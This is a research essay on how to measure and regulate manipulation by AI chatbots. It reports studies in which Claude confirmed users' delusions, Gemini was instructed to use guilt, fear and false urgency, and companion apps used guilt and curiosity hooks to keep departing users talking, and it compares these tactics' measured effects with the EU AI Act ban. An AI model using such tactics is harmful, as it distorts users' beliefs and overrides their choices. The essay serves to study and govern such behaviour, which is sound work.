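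The researchers looked for *disempowerment potential*, the risk that a conversation will leave someone with inaccurate beliefs, value judgements that aren't authentically their own, or actions that conflict with their values. The first part depends on the facts and the other two on the person's own values, much as in Tarsney's test. Where the risk was moderate or severe, the researchers also looked for signs that the distortion had happened, such as regret or actions based on a false belief.

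| Type of distortion | Example of a severe case | Conversations with severe potential | Conversations with signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | Claude confirms a delusion | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgement | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to Claude | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | None found |
| Action | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.018% |

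The rates varied by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with under 1% of those about software development. Severe cases were rare, but Sharma and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion.

Users often welcomed Claude's responses at the time. Some asked it to confirm that they were under surveillance, and it replied with words such as "CONFIRMED". Others asked what to say to a partner, and when Claude wrote a complete script, they replied "perfect".

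Users' later reactions in the same conversation depended on the kind of distortion. Some who had sent messages written by Claude to partners or relatives expressed regret, saying things such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Most of those who had adopted false beliefs still held them, even when they had lost money or relationships by acting on them.

The true rates could be higher or lower than these. Sharma and colleagues saw only single conversations, so they missed anyone who regretted a decision but didn't return to tell Claude. Their classifier could also have raised false alarms. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a person's rating, but there were only four levels, so a classifier that always answered "mild" would be within one level on every conversation except the severe ones. Because severe cases are rare, a false-alarm rate of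 0.05% could account for about two-thirds of the severe reality distortion in the table. The researchers warn against treating their figures as precise.

The study also has no comparison group. In the most common pattern of reality distortion, users sought confirmation and built on it, and some of them might have found that confirmation elsewhere. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the increase came from changes in the models, in the users or in who left ratings. Their study is therefore more useful for deciding which conversations to investigate than for measuring how much harm Claude caused.

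### Can approval or regret replace endorsement?

Sharma and colleagues' results suggest that user ratings, which companies already collect, are not a reliable sign that people endorse a chatbot's influence. Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential more often than to conversations in general. This was also true of conversations with signs that users had adopted false beliefs.

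Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try the sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They mostly said that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than people who chose the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. So approval may be a fair measure of how pleasant a conversation was, but not of whether the user would endorse its influence. Approval can also fade, as it did for Kirk and colleagues' relationship-seeking versions, so first-day ratings may overstate how much people will approve after a month.

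Regret seems closer to what Tarsney wants to know, because it involves looking back at a decision. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave much lower ratings when there were signs that they had acted against their own values. But people regret only what they recognise as a mistake, so someone who still believes in a conspiracy won't regret believing in it. In their five-day trial, Akbulut and colleagues found no difference in regret between people with personalised chatbots and people with ordinary ones. This might mean that personalisation did no harm, or that people hadn't noticed the harm it did.

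Regret can also produce false alarms. Someone who takes a job on sound advice may regret it when the company unexpectedly closes a month later. To distinguish harmful influence from bad luck, an auditor could ask whether the decision was reasonable given what the person could have known at the time.

Better still, auditors could give people the missing information before asking whether they still endorse what they did. Akbulut and colleagues debriefed participants at the end of the trial, telling them which chatbot they had used and why. An auditor could add the strongest evidence against the chatbot's advice, then wait a few days before asking. This would approximate Tarsney's third measurement and cost much less than a separate study, although the chatbot's earlier influence might still affect the answers.

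### Can simulated users replace people?

Auditors could avoid most of the costs and ethical problems of trials by having language models play the users. These models can provoke a chatbot into using manipulative techniques, but an audit that measures effects on users also requires them to react as people would.

Tests on customer-service tasks suggest that simulated users often don't behave like real people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people. The simulated users were too cooperative, showed little realistic frustration and gave more positive feedback than the people did. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues found that an assistant's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model simulated the user. Simulation was least accurate for speakers of African American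 Vernacular English and Indian English, so an audit that relied on it could miss problems that mainly affect those groups.

*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) points out that each simulated conversation can look realistic even when the whole collection differs from what real users would produce. Reading the conversations may therefore not reveal the difference. For example, it might be believable that one customer accepts a chatbot's first offer without complaint, but not that nearly all customers do.

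*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) tested something closer to persuasion. None of the models could reproduce people's initial opinions, and their changes of opinion also differed significantly from those of the people they were imitating. When the researchers supplied realistic starting opinions, some models' changes no longer differed significantly from people's.

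An auditor might therefore survey real users first and simulate only their response to the chatbot, after checking the simulation against a smaller human trial. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) describes one way to check, by showing models the same arguments that people have read and comparing the models' changes of mind with those the people confirmed. But both papers concern how opinions change after someone encounters an argument. To replace Tarsney's third measurement, a simulator would also have to predict what a particular person would endorse after reading the evidence and thinking it over, and an auditor could check those predictions only by asking real people.

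## Do manipulative techniques and measured effects go together?

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that large differences in how often Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues often made little difference to how effectively it changed people's beliefs and behaviour. They had designed their experiments to look for a link between the two, and pointed out that a strong one would let an auditor count techniques before release and skip most of the trials on people.

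### One model, two sets of instructions

The researchers ran nine studies, covering three subjects in each of three countries. In the policy studies, participants considered a national issue, such as whether police should use live facial recognition. In the finance studies, they divided a hypothetical sum between two fictitious funds, one steady and one risky. In the health studies, they chose between two fictitious supplements, such as a fast sleeping tablet that leaves some people groggy and a slower one that doesn't.

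Participants rated their view from 0 to 100, and the researchers randomly assigned them to one of three groups:

- **Told to use cues.** Gemini argued for an assigned side over at least five exchanges, with instructions to use manipulative cues.
- **Covert goal only.** Gemini argued for an assigned side, but its instructions didn't ask for cues and told it not to deceive anyone.
- **Cards.** Participants read one-sided information cards and didn't talk to an AI system.

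The researchers took eight cues from El-Sayed and colleagues' list:

- appeals to guilt;
- appeals to fear that exaggerate or invent a danger;
- "othering and maligning", which means disparaging or unfairly blaming outsiders;
- sowing doubt about the person's environment, such as the people and news media they rely on;
- sowing doubt about the person's own perception, as in gaslighting;
- false promises;
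- pressure to conform;
- false urgency or scarcity.

An AI judge checked the replies for these cues, but only in the policy studies, because the researchers had validated it only on that subject. On clear examples that experts had labelled, it was right 94.8% of the time. On a harder set of replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, it matched human labels only 57.3% of the time. When experts labelled a few of these hard cases, they agreed weakly with the judge (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) and no better than chance with ordinary raters.

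The judge found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies when Gemini had instructions to use cues, and in 8.8% when it had only the covert goal. Appeals to fear, disparaging outsiders and appeals to guilt were the most common.

The researchers measured changes in belief according to where participants started. For those who were neutral or already leaned towards the assigned side, a belief counted as "strengthened" if they moved at least half of the remaining distance, for example from 60 to 80. For those who started on the other side, a belief counted as "flipped" if they crossed the midpoint.

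The researchers also asked every participant for two commitments, one involving money. In the policy studies, participants could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus of about three dollars to a campaign group. In finance, they could ask to see an adviser and stake a smaller bonus on the strategy they had just chosen. In health, they could ask to see an adviser and give up part of a bonus for a trial of the supplement. The researchers had also invented the campaign groups and the investment returns, and explained this afterwards.

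### Three exceptions out of twelve

The table gives the share of people who showed each outcome, calculated from the published counts.

| Outcome | Cards | Covert goal only | Told to use cues | Significant difference between the two AI groups? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: belief strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% | No |
| Policy: belief flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% | No |
| Policy: signed petition | 34% | 39% | 40% | No |
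| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% | No |
| Finance: belief strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% | Yes |
| Finance: belief flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% | No |
| Finance: asked for adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% | No |
| Finance: staked bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% | No |
| Health: belief strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% | Yes |
| Health: belief flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% | Yes |
| Health: asked for adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% | No |
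| Health: paid for trial | 10% | 10% | 11% | No |

In policy and finance, talking to Gemini changed more beliefs than reading the cards did, whether or not Gemini had instructions to use cues. This fits Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that AI systems persuade mainly by supplying information. If one-sided arguments cause most of the change in beliefs, guilt and fear may not add much.

The cues may still have had an effect. The group that faced more of them had the higher percentage on all twelve outcomes, although some of the gaps were tiny. In policy, 3.7 percentage points more people flipped in that group, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 points fewer to 10 points more. The trial therefore makes a very large effect unlikely but does not rule out one that could matter in a close election.

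The comparison was also only between more cues and fewer. If cues occurred at random, about 84% of five-reply conversations in the first group would contain at least one, compared with 37% in the covert-goal group. Cues probably cluster in particular conversations, which would lower both figures, but many people in the covert-goal group must still have encountered some.

The three exceptions are hard to interpret because nobody counted the cues in those studies. The instructions also differed in more than one way. Akbulut and colleagues mention a ban on deception only for the covert-goal group, so false claims, rather than guilt or fear, might explain why the other version persuaded more people.

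In the health studies, the version with instructions to use cues may have done better than the covert-goal version simply because it was less tedious to talk to. Participants rated it 3.3 out of 5 for being knowledgeable and 3.2 for being helpful, compared with 2.8 and 2.7 for the covert-goal version. In the policy studies, both versions scored above 4. The researchers suggest that Gemini's safety training on health may have made the covert-goal version stick closely to the information in its instructions, which made it less engaging. That would also explain why it strengthened fewer preferences than the cards did.

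Results in India also differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. In policy and health, for example, people in India strengthened their beliefs less often but made more commitments. These comparisons combined all three groups, including the people who only read cards, so they don't show that manipulative cues work differently in India. But given these differences, a company shouldn't assume its UK results will hold there.

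### Which cues went with more change?

Akbulut and colleagues also tested whether people in the policy studies changed more when particular cues appeared in their conversations. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less belief change, while disparaging outsiders and sowing doubt about the environment were associated with more. No cue correlated significantly with petitions or donations.

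Fear and guilt may put people off, but because Gemini chose when to use each cue, people's existing views could also have affected both which cues it used and how easily they were persuaded. Someone who says they will never accept facial recognition might prompt a warning about terrorism, and was unlikely to change their mind whatever Gemini wrote. Someone who already distrusts the news might prompt remarks about biased journalists, and that distrust could also make them easy to persuade. The policy issue could matter too, if Gemini used a certain cue more often on issues where people have weak opinions.

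The researchers did not correct these correlations for how many they tested. Even if cues had no effect, twenty tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce one false finding on average.

The judge's mistakes could instead hide real links. In the simplest model of measurement error, the observed correlation is the true one multiplied by the square root of the measure's reliability. If the cue labels had a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.20 would appear as 0.20 × √0.5, or about 0.14. These mistakes can't explain why the two AI groups had such similar results in policy, though, because comparing the groups doesn't depend on how individual conversations were labeled.

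Even a perfect correlation would have linked cues only to persuasion, not to harm, because "efficacy" here counts any shift towards the assigned side. Moving someone out of a risky fund they couldn't afford counts as much as moving them into it, and the study didn't measure what participants would have endorsed after seeing both sides.

### Saying goodbye to a companion app

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) reports experiments in which technique and effect were much more closely linked. It examines what companion apps do when a user tries to leave. In three sets of chatbot conversations, 11% to 23% included a goodbye, which gives an app a chance to respond before the user goes.

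The researchers first audited six popular companion apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and said goodbye. Two of the researchers then checked 200 replies from each app for six tactics, including guilt and hints that the user would miss something. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies used at least one tactic, with rates from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on well-being, used none.

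In an experiment to measure the effects, 1,161 adults talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. The chatbot replied with either a neutral farewell or one of five messages modelled on those in the audit, and people could then leave or keep talking for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

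| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | – | 0.23 | 46 |
| Suggests the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 0.98 | 48 |
| Claims to need the user | 21% | 0.93 | 70 |
| Demands an answer | 20% | 1.46 | 60 |
| Hints at something the user will miss | 16% | 3.60 | 43 |
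| Pretends to hold the user back | 13% | 1.59 | 74 |

All five tactics kept people talking longer than the neutral farewell. The hint, "before you go, I want to say one more thing", worked best. It worked just as well in another experiment with 1,160 people, whether they had chatted for five minutes or fifteen. The hint made them more curious but didn't make them expect to enjoy the conversation more.

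These effects are large relative to the neutral farewell but small in absolute terms. People who received the hint stayed for an average of 98 seconds, compared with 16 seconds after a neutral farewell. Much of the extra engagement also came from people who were still trying to leave, since any further message counted as engagement, even "Are you threatening me?" The researchers read about 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, and in 75% of them the person repeated that they wanted to leave.

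### Why the link was clearer there

De Freitas and colleagues chose the tactic and gave it to everyone in a group at the same moment and in the same words. With Gemini, whether a cue appeared, which one and when all depended on what the model generated, and most of its replies contained none even when its instructions called for them. Randomly assigning people to one fixed message is a much better way to find out what that message does.

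The neutral farewell also gave people nothing to respond to, whereas both versions of Gemini had already argued one side. A guilt appeal adds less when someone has just read five paragraphs of arguments. To make the experiments comparable, researchers could write two versions of the same policy argument, identical except that one ends with a guilt appeal.

The outcomes also differed in how much they required of people. Replying to a chatbot takes a few seconds, and a question or a plea can prompt a reply even from someone it hasn't persuaded. Changing your view of the minimum wage or giving away part of a bonus is harder. Commitments that cost money did not differ significantly between the two versions of Gemini in any of the three subjects.

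Finally, the tactics were easier to identify. The two researchers agreed almost perfectly on which farewells were manipulative, partly because they had developed the categories together. It also helped that the user had just said they were leaving. It is much harder to tell from a conversation about facial recognition whether a warning about crime exaggerates the danger.

Despite these differences, guilt did poorly in both sets of studies. The companion that claimed to need its user produced the smallest increase in messages, and feelings of guilt did not explain the effect of any tactic. But brief conversations with an unfamiliar chatbot may be a poor test of guilt, because people usually feel it towards someone they are close to. The results might differ for users who have talked to a companion every night for six months.

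### What Google did with the two measures

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which came out before the full study, found that Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with or without instructions to persuade. However, a trial with 610 people in the UK found no significant difference in efficacy between the two models.

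Google based its safety decision mainly on efficacy. Its threshold for harmful manipulation concerns models that could change beliefs and behaviour enough to cause severe harm, and neither model came near the level that would trigger an alert. Relying on efficacy is reasonable for a threshold about severe harm, but the trial was too small to detect a modest increase. A total of 421 people talked to an AI system in the reported comparison. Even if each model had been tested on that many people, the trial could reliably have detected only a difference of about ten percentage points or more.

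A later model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), reports a maximum odds ratio of 3.6 for belief change compared with people who didn't use AI. At that ratio, a 30% chance of belief change would rise to about 61%. The figure was the same for Gemini 3 Pro and remained below the alert threshold. The card gives no rate for manipulative cues, so it doesn't show whether the increase from the previous generation continued. In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) stated that Gemini 3.7 Flash had also reached none of its framework's capability levels.

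### Can cue counts predict harm?

A low count of manipulative cues is poor evidence that a chatbot has little influence. When given only a covert goal, Gemini used cues in fewer than one reply in eleven, yet it flipped 46% of the people who disagreed with its assigned policy position, compared with 31% for the cards. A company that cut its chatbot's cue rate from 30% to 9% could fairly call the chatbot less manipulative in process terms, but not much less able to change its users' politics.

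Adding up counts of different cues makes prediction even harder. Suppose one version of a chatbot makes twelve guilt appeals per hundred replies, and another disparages outsiders six times per hundred. The first has twice the count, but the second would change more minds if the correlations in the policy studies reflect real effects.

An auditor could instead weight each technique by its measured effect. In the companion apps, hints that the user would miss something made up about 15% of the uses of the five tactics that the researchers later tested. If each tactic has the same effect in the apps as it had in the experiment, those hints would account for about 39% of the extra messages. Complaints about leaving too soon were more common, and a company that removed them instead of the hints would eliminate twice as many manipulative replies but only about half as many extra messages.

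Companies are unlikely to discover this from complaints. People recognised the hint as more manipulative than a neutral farewell, but it didn't make them more inclined to quit the app or warn others about it. The replies that annoyed people most, such as claims to need them, were less effective at getting them to stay.

The weight given to a technique in one setting may not apply in another. A hint that keeps someone chatting for another minute might do nothing to sell them an investment fund. The weights would also have to reflect harm, not just persuasion or time spent. An extra minute with an AI companion does most people very little harm, but the same tactic could matter a great deal to a user who has just said, at two in the morning, that they need to sleep.

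The measured rate of manipulative cues can also depend on whether the users are real or simulated. When Akbulut and colleagues had language models play the participants, the share of replies with cues rose from 30.3% to 64.5% for the version instructed to use them, and from 8.8% to 22.3% for the covert-goal version. An audit that relied on simulated users would have ranked the two versions correctly but reported more than twice the rate of cues that real people encountered.

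A strong test of whether cue counts predict harm would need many models with different cue rates and the same measure of harm for each. So far, the evidence from Google comes from two versions of one model and a small comparison between two generations. This is enough to reject the assumption that more cues always mean more influence, but not enough to show that cue counts can never help with prediction. A count of one well-defined technique, at a point in the conversation where researchers have already shown its effect, is a more promising predictor than a total for the whole conversation.

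## How can the two tests be combined in one standard?

Manipulative techniques and measured effects don't reliably go together, so a designer who uses both tests has to decide what happens when they disagree. There are three main options:

- **Both-tests rule.** Forbid influence only if it fails the process test and the outcome test.
- **Either-test rule.** Forbid influence if it fails at least one of them.
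- **Conduct rule with outcome checks.** Give the system a rule about its methods, measure what happens to users, and revise the rule when the measurements show that it has missed something.

All three rules would forbid the fitness assistant that hides the risks of over-exercise until its user gets injured. The both-tests rule would permit the shaming message that improves someone's health and the sound diet advice that leads to an eating disorder, and the either-test rule would forbid both.

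A conduct rule would forbid the shaming message whatever happened next. It would permit the diet advice, but the outcome checks might reveal the eating disorders. The company could then write a safety rule about giving diet advice to people at risk without calling the advice manipulative.

### A thousand conversations

Real tests also make mistakes, and combining the tests changes how many they make. Suppose a panel has established that 100 out of 1,000 conversations are manipulative. The process test catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 10% of the other 900. The outcome test catches 60% of the 100 and wrongly flags 5% of the 900.

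If the tests make their errors independently, the both-tests rule catches 0.80 × 0.60 = 48% of the manipulative conversations and wrongly flags 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5% of the acceptable ones. The either-test rule misses manipulative conversations only when both tests miss them, so it misses 0.20 × 0.40 = 8% of them. It wrongly flags 1 − (0.90 × 0.95) = 14.5% of the acceptable ones.

| Rule | Manipulative conversations caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
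|---|---|---|---|
| Process test alone | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| Outcome test alone | 60 | 45 | 57% |
| Both-tests rule | 48 | About 5 | 91% |
| Either-test rule | 92 | About 130 | 41% |

The best choice depends on how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm. With these numbers, the both-tests rule does the least damage overall if a miss is less than about 2.7 times as bad as a false alarm. The process test alone is best if a miss is between about 2.7 and 3.4 times as bad, and the either-test rule is best above that.

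When manipulation is rarer, a larger share of the either-test rule's flags are false alarms. If only 20 of the 1,000 conversations were manipulative, the rule would catch about 18 of them and raise about 142 false alarms.

### Why the errors would not be independent

Some conversations are hard to assess with either test. When a user has just lost a parent, a kind chatbot will use emotional language, which a process judge may mistake for manipulation. The user may also feel worse a week later because of the death, and an outcome test may wrongly count this as harm caused by the chatbot.

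Suppose 90 of the 900 acceptable conversations are emotional in this way. The process test wrongly flags 55% of them and 5% of the rest, and the outcome test wrongly flags 27.5% and 2.5%. The process test still raises 90 false alarms and the outcome test 45, as before. But the both-tests rule now raises about 15 false alarms instead of about five, because the two tests tend to wrongly flag the same conversations.

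Both tests may also miss the same manipulation. If a chatbot leaves out an important fact, a judge who reads the conversation and a user who never learns the fact may both fail to notice. The either-test rule would then catch fewer than 92 cases.

The two tests could also tend to miss different cases. A process judge might catch open guilt trips that did no harm, while follow-up interviews might reveal that the chatbot had misled other people with carefully selected facts. The tests would then overlap less than chance predicts, so the either-test rule would catch more than 92 cases and the both-tests rule fewer than 48.

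The four error rates therefore don't determine how well either combined rule would work, because the results also depend on how the tests' errors overlap. The both-tests rule could catch from 40 to 60 manipulative conversations, with up to 45 false alarms. The either-test rule could catch from 80 to all 100, with 90 to 135 false alarms. To measure the overlap for its own tests, a company would have to ask people to review a sample of conversations, including some that neither test flagged.

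### Using outcomes to revise a conduct rule

The same example shows how outcome checks can improve a conduct rule. The process test passes 830 conversations, 20 of which are manipulative. If the two tests' errors are independent, the outcome test flags about 53 of the 830, including 12 of the manipulative ones. Reviewers would then have about 53 conversations to read instead of 830.

Suppose they find that 10 of the 12 use the same trick of describing the cost of cancelling a subscription in detail but not the cost of keeping it. The company can add this trick to its rule. If the process test then detects the trick reliably, it will catch 90 of the 100 manipulative conversations.

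This approach is also the most practical of the three because a company can check a conduct rule by following up with a sample of users, while the both-tests and either-test rules require an outcome for every conversation judged.

Using outcomes to relax the rule is more dangerous. A company might find that sulking does its users no measurable harm and decide to allow it. If it did this with every method that seemed harmless, its conduct rule would gradually turn into the both-tests rule. Outcome data can give reviewers a reason to reconsider a rule, for example because it forbids encouragement that users value. But they should also have to find the method acceptable in itself before they permit it.

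### The EU's rule

The EU's AI Act contains a demanding version of the both-tests rule. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, divide the ban on manipulation in Article 5(1)(a) into four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
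3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They do so by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, which leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The standard also requires a plausible causal link between the technique, the behaviour and the harm. The condition about techniques is a process test, and the condition about harm is an outcome test. The condition about distorted behaviour is a mix of both, because it concerns how well people can decide as well as what they decide.

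The process part is fairly broad. Any of the three kinds of technique is enough, so the standard has an "or" inside the larger "and", much like Kenton and colleagues' definition. Nobody has to intend the manipulation either. The guidelines mention systems that learn manipulative techniques from their training data, or because those techniques earn better feedback from people. They exempt incidental manipulation if the provider has taken suitable precautions against significant harm that is reasonably likely.

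In July 2026, an amendment to the AI Act added bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The law firm Osborne Clarke's comparison of the old and new texts, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows that the amendment did not change the ban on manipulation.

### What the harm condition lets through

The ban applies only when all its conditions hold, so it can't cover manipulation that fails the harm condition. If only five of the 100 manipulative conversations were likely to cause significant harm, the ban would not cover the other 95, even with perfect enforcement.

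One gap is small losses spread across many people. Suppose a chatbot uses false urgency to sell a €20 subscription to a million people who would not otherwise have bought it. Together they lose €20 million, but hardly anyone loses enough for the harm to be called significant. Under the guidelines, the number of people affected is relevant, but the effect on each individual should also be material and significant. Akbulut and colleagues point out that low-level harm to individuals may add up to large-scale harm to society, which is one reason their experiments measured milder outcomes than the Act requires.

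Political manipulation is another gap. Tegan Cohen (2023), in *Regulating Manipulative Artificial Intelligence*, argues that someone who manipulates a voter deprives them of the authorship of their vote. The 2021 draft she discusses covered only physical and psychological harm. The guidelines now also cover financial and economic harm, but a voter whom a chatbot tricks into switching candidates may suffer none of these harms. The guidelines mention wider harm to society mainly as something that can make the other kinds worse.

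Some influence may also take too long to show up in anyone's behaviour. Franklin, Moreira Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, warn that a system could change people's preferences now and their behaviour much later. They wanted the draft Act to cover distorted preferences as well, but the final text still refers to behaviour.

The guidelines partly meet this concern. They count interference with how people form opinions and beliefs, and they cover delayed harm if it is reasonably likely. The link could still be hard to prove in practice. If Alice, whose assistant taught her to stop worrying about fast food, had a heart attack ten years later, a regulator would have to trace it to conversations she had enjoyed.

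Defenders of the threshold can reply that other laws cover much of what it allows. According to the guidelines, EU consumer law has no threshold of significant harm. A misleading or aggressive commercial practice is illegal if it is likely to lead the average consumer to a decision they would not otherwise have made. The EU's Court of Justice has also held that accurate information can mislead if a business presents it in a distorting way. The €20 subscription would therefore probably be illegal anyway. This reply is less convincing for the voter, who hasn't bought anything, although the EU also has rules on political advertising and online platforms.

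Nobody yet knows how much the threshold matters in practice. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reports that about a year after the ban took effect in February 2025, regulators had announced no enforcement action.

The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) found that most of the member states consulted saw no need to change the list of banned practices, largely because they had little experience with it. But the Commission plans to monitor AI companions, addictive design and how national authorities interpret "significant financial harm" in fraud cases.

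### Which test does a developer's rule apply?

Developers write their own rules too. Akbulut and colleagues note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have referred to harmful manipulation or related ideas in public documents such as model cards and model specifications. We can work out which test a sentence in such a document applies by asking what evidence would show that a model had broken it. The rules in this table are invented.

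| Rule | Evidence that a model broke it | Test |
|---|---|---|
| "Never invent a deadline" | The conversation and the real deadline | Process |
| "Never steer users into choices that harm them" | What happened to the users | Outcome, judged by harm |
| "Never move users towards choices they would reject if well informed" | What users choose once they have the facts and time to think | Outcome, judged by endorsement |
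| "Never use methods that users would object to if they understood them" | The conversation, and users' opinions of the method once someone explains it | Process, judged by the user's own standard |
| "Respect users' autonomy" | Unclear until the developer defines autonomy | Could be either |

The two rules that refer to informed users are easy to confuse. A chatbot that sulks until its user goes to the gym may break the rule about methods but not the one about choices, because the user may object to the sulking but be glad they went.

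Google uses different tests for different purposes. Its researchers' experiments build on a definition by El-Sayed and colleagues, who call an AI system's output manipulative if it meets three conditions:

- It is likely to shape, reinforce or change people's behaviour, beliefs or preferences.
- It does this by exploiting cognitive biases and heuristics or by misrepresenting information.
- It is likely to subvert or degrade people's decision-making.

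This is a process test, because it doesn't depend on whether the resulting change is good or bad. The word "likely" also means that evaluators don't have to prove intent or wait for an effect. Google's threshold for severe harm, however, relies mainly on efficacy, which is closer to an outcome test.

### Conduct, release and liability

A conduct rule is the best way to govern a model's own behavior. During a conversation, a model may be able to tell that it is about to invent a deadline, but it can't know whether the user will be better off in a month.

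A rule that counts influence as manipulation only when it fails both tests would be especially risky for AI models. A model could excuse a lie by predicting that the lie would help, much as the models studied by Williams and colleagues justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. A rule that counts failing either test as manipulation is too strict, and might lead a model to withhold an accurate diagnosis because the news would make the patient miserable. A separate rule about careful advice can cover harm that the model can foresee.

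**A release decision** concerns a whole system, and evaluators can use conversations and trials together. The either-test rule suits it well, provided that failing a test leads to an investigation rather than an automatic ban. A false alarm usually takes the company some time to investigate, while a missed problem could affect every user. The company should therefore investigate a chatbot that often uses manipulative cues, even if a small trial finds no harm, and one that uses few cues but moves people away from their informed opinions.

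European law permits some testing of this kind. According to the Commission's guidelines, the Act doesn't apply to research and testing before a system goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. Developers can therefore experiment with techniques that might be illegal in a consumer product.

The right standard for **legal liability** depends on the consequences for the company. Requiring both tests makes sense for a ban with fines as heavy as the AI Act's, where wrongly punishing a company is a serious mistake. Under the guidelines, authorities should interpret the prohibitions narrowly because the fines are so high. But a regulator who only wants a company to remove a false countdown from its website shouldn't have to show that the countdown seriously harmed someone.

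A claim for compensation requires some damage, but the person may not have to prove that anyone meant to manipulate them. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* notes that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive allows AI software to count as a product under no-fault liability. A court still needs some account of what went wrong, or the company could have to pay for every honest answer that someone later regretted acting on.

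### The case against a single definition

A single definition for all three uses has some advantages. Customers would know what a promise of "no manipulation" meant, and a company couldn't switch to a weaker definition when the results were bad. With separate definitions, a company's lawyers might also advise it to write a less demanding internal rule if courts treated every breach of that rule as evidence against the company.

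But a definition that works for one purpose can work badly for another. If a model applied the Act's definition to its own conversations, it could sulk, flatter and lie as long as nobody was likely to suffer significant harm. Evaluators also couldn't ethically test that definition directly in a trial.

A strict conduct rule would be just as unsuitable for the other purposes. If it were law, a single guilt trip could expose a company to an enormous fine. As a condition of release, it might keep almost every chatbot off the market. A system that had 100 million conversations a day and broke the rule in one of every 100,000 would break it 1,000 times a day. That rate may be low enough for release, but it would be odd to tell the model that those 1,000 guilt trips were acceptable.

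Using the same name for separate definitions also causes problems. The Commission's guidelines use "harmful manipulation" as their heading for the ban, which applies only if significant harm has occurred or is likely. Akbulut and colleagues use the phrase interchangeably with "manipulation" because they think manipulation always harms people's decision-making process. Someone who knew only the legal meaning might take the 8.8% cue rate from their policy studies to mean that about one reply in eleven broke European law.

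A company can avoid this confusion by stating with each result which definition it used and what evidence would count as a breach. It might say that a chatbot used listed techniques in 2% of test conversations, that a trial found no movement away from people's informed choices, and that its lawyers consider significant harm unlikely. A regulator could then challenge one of these statements without rejecting the others.
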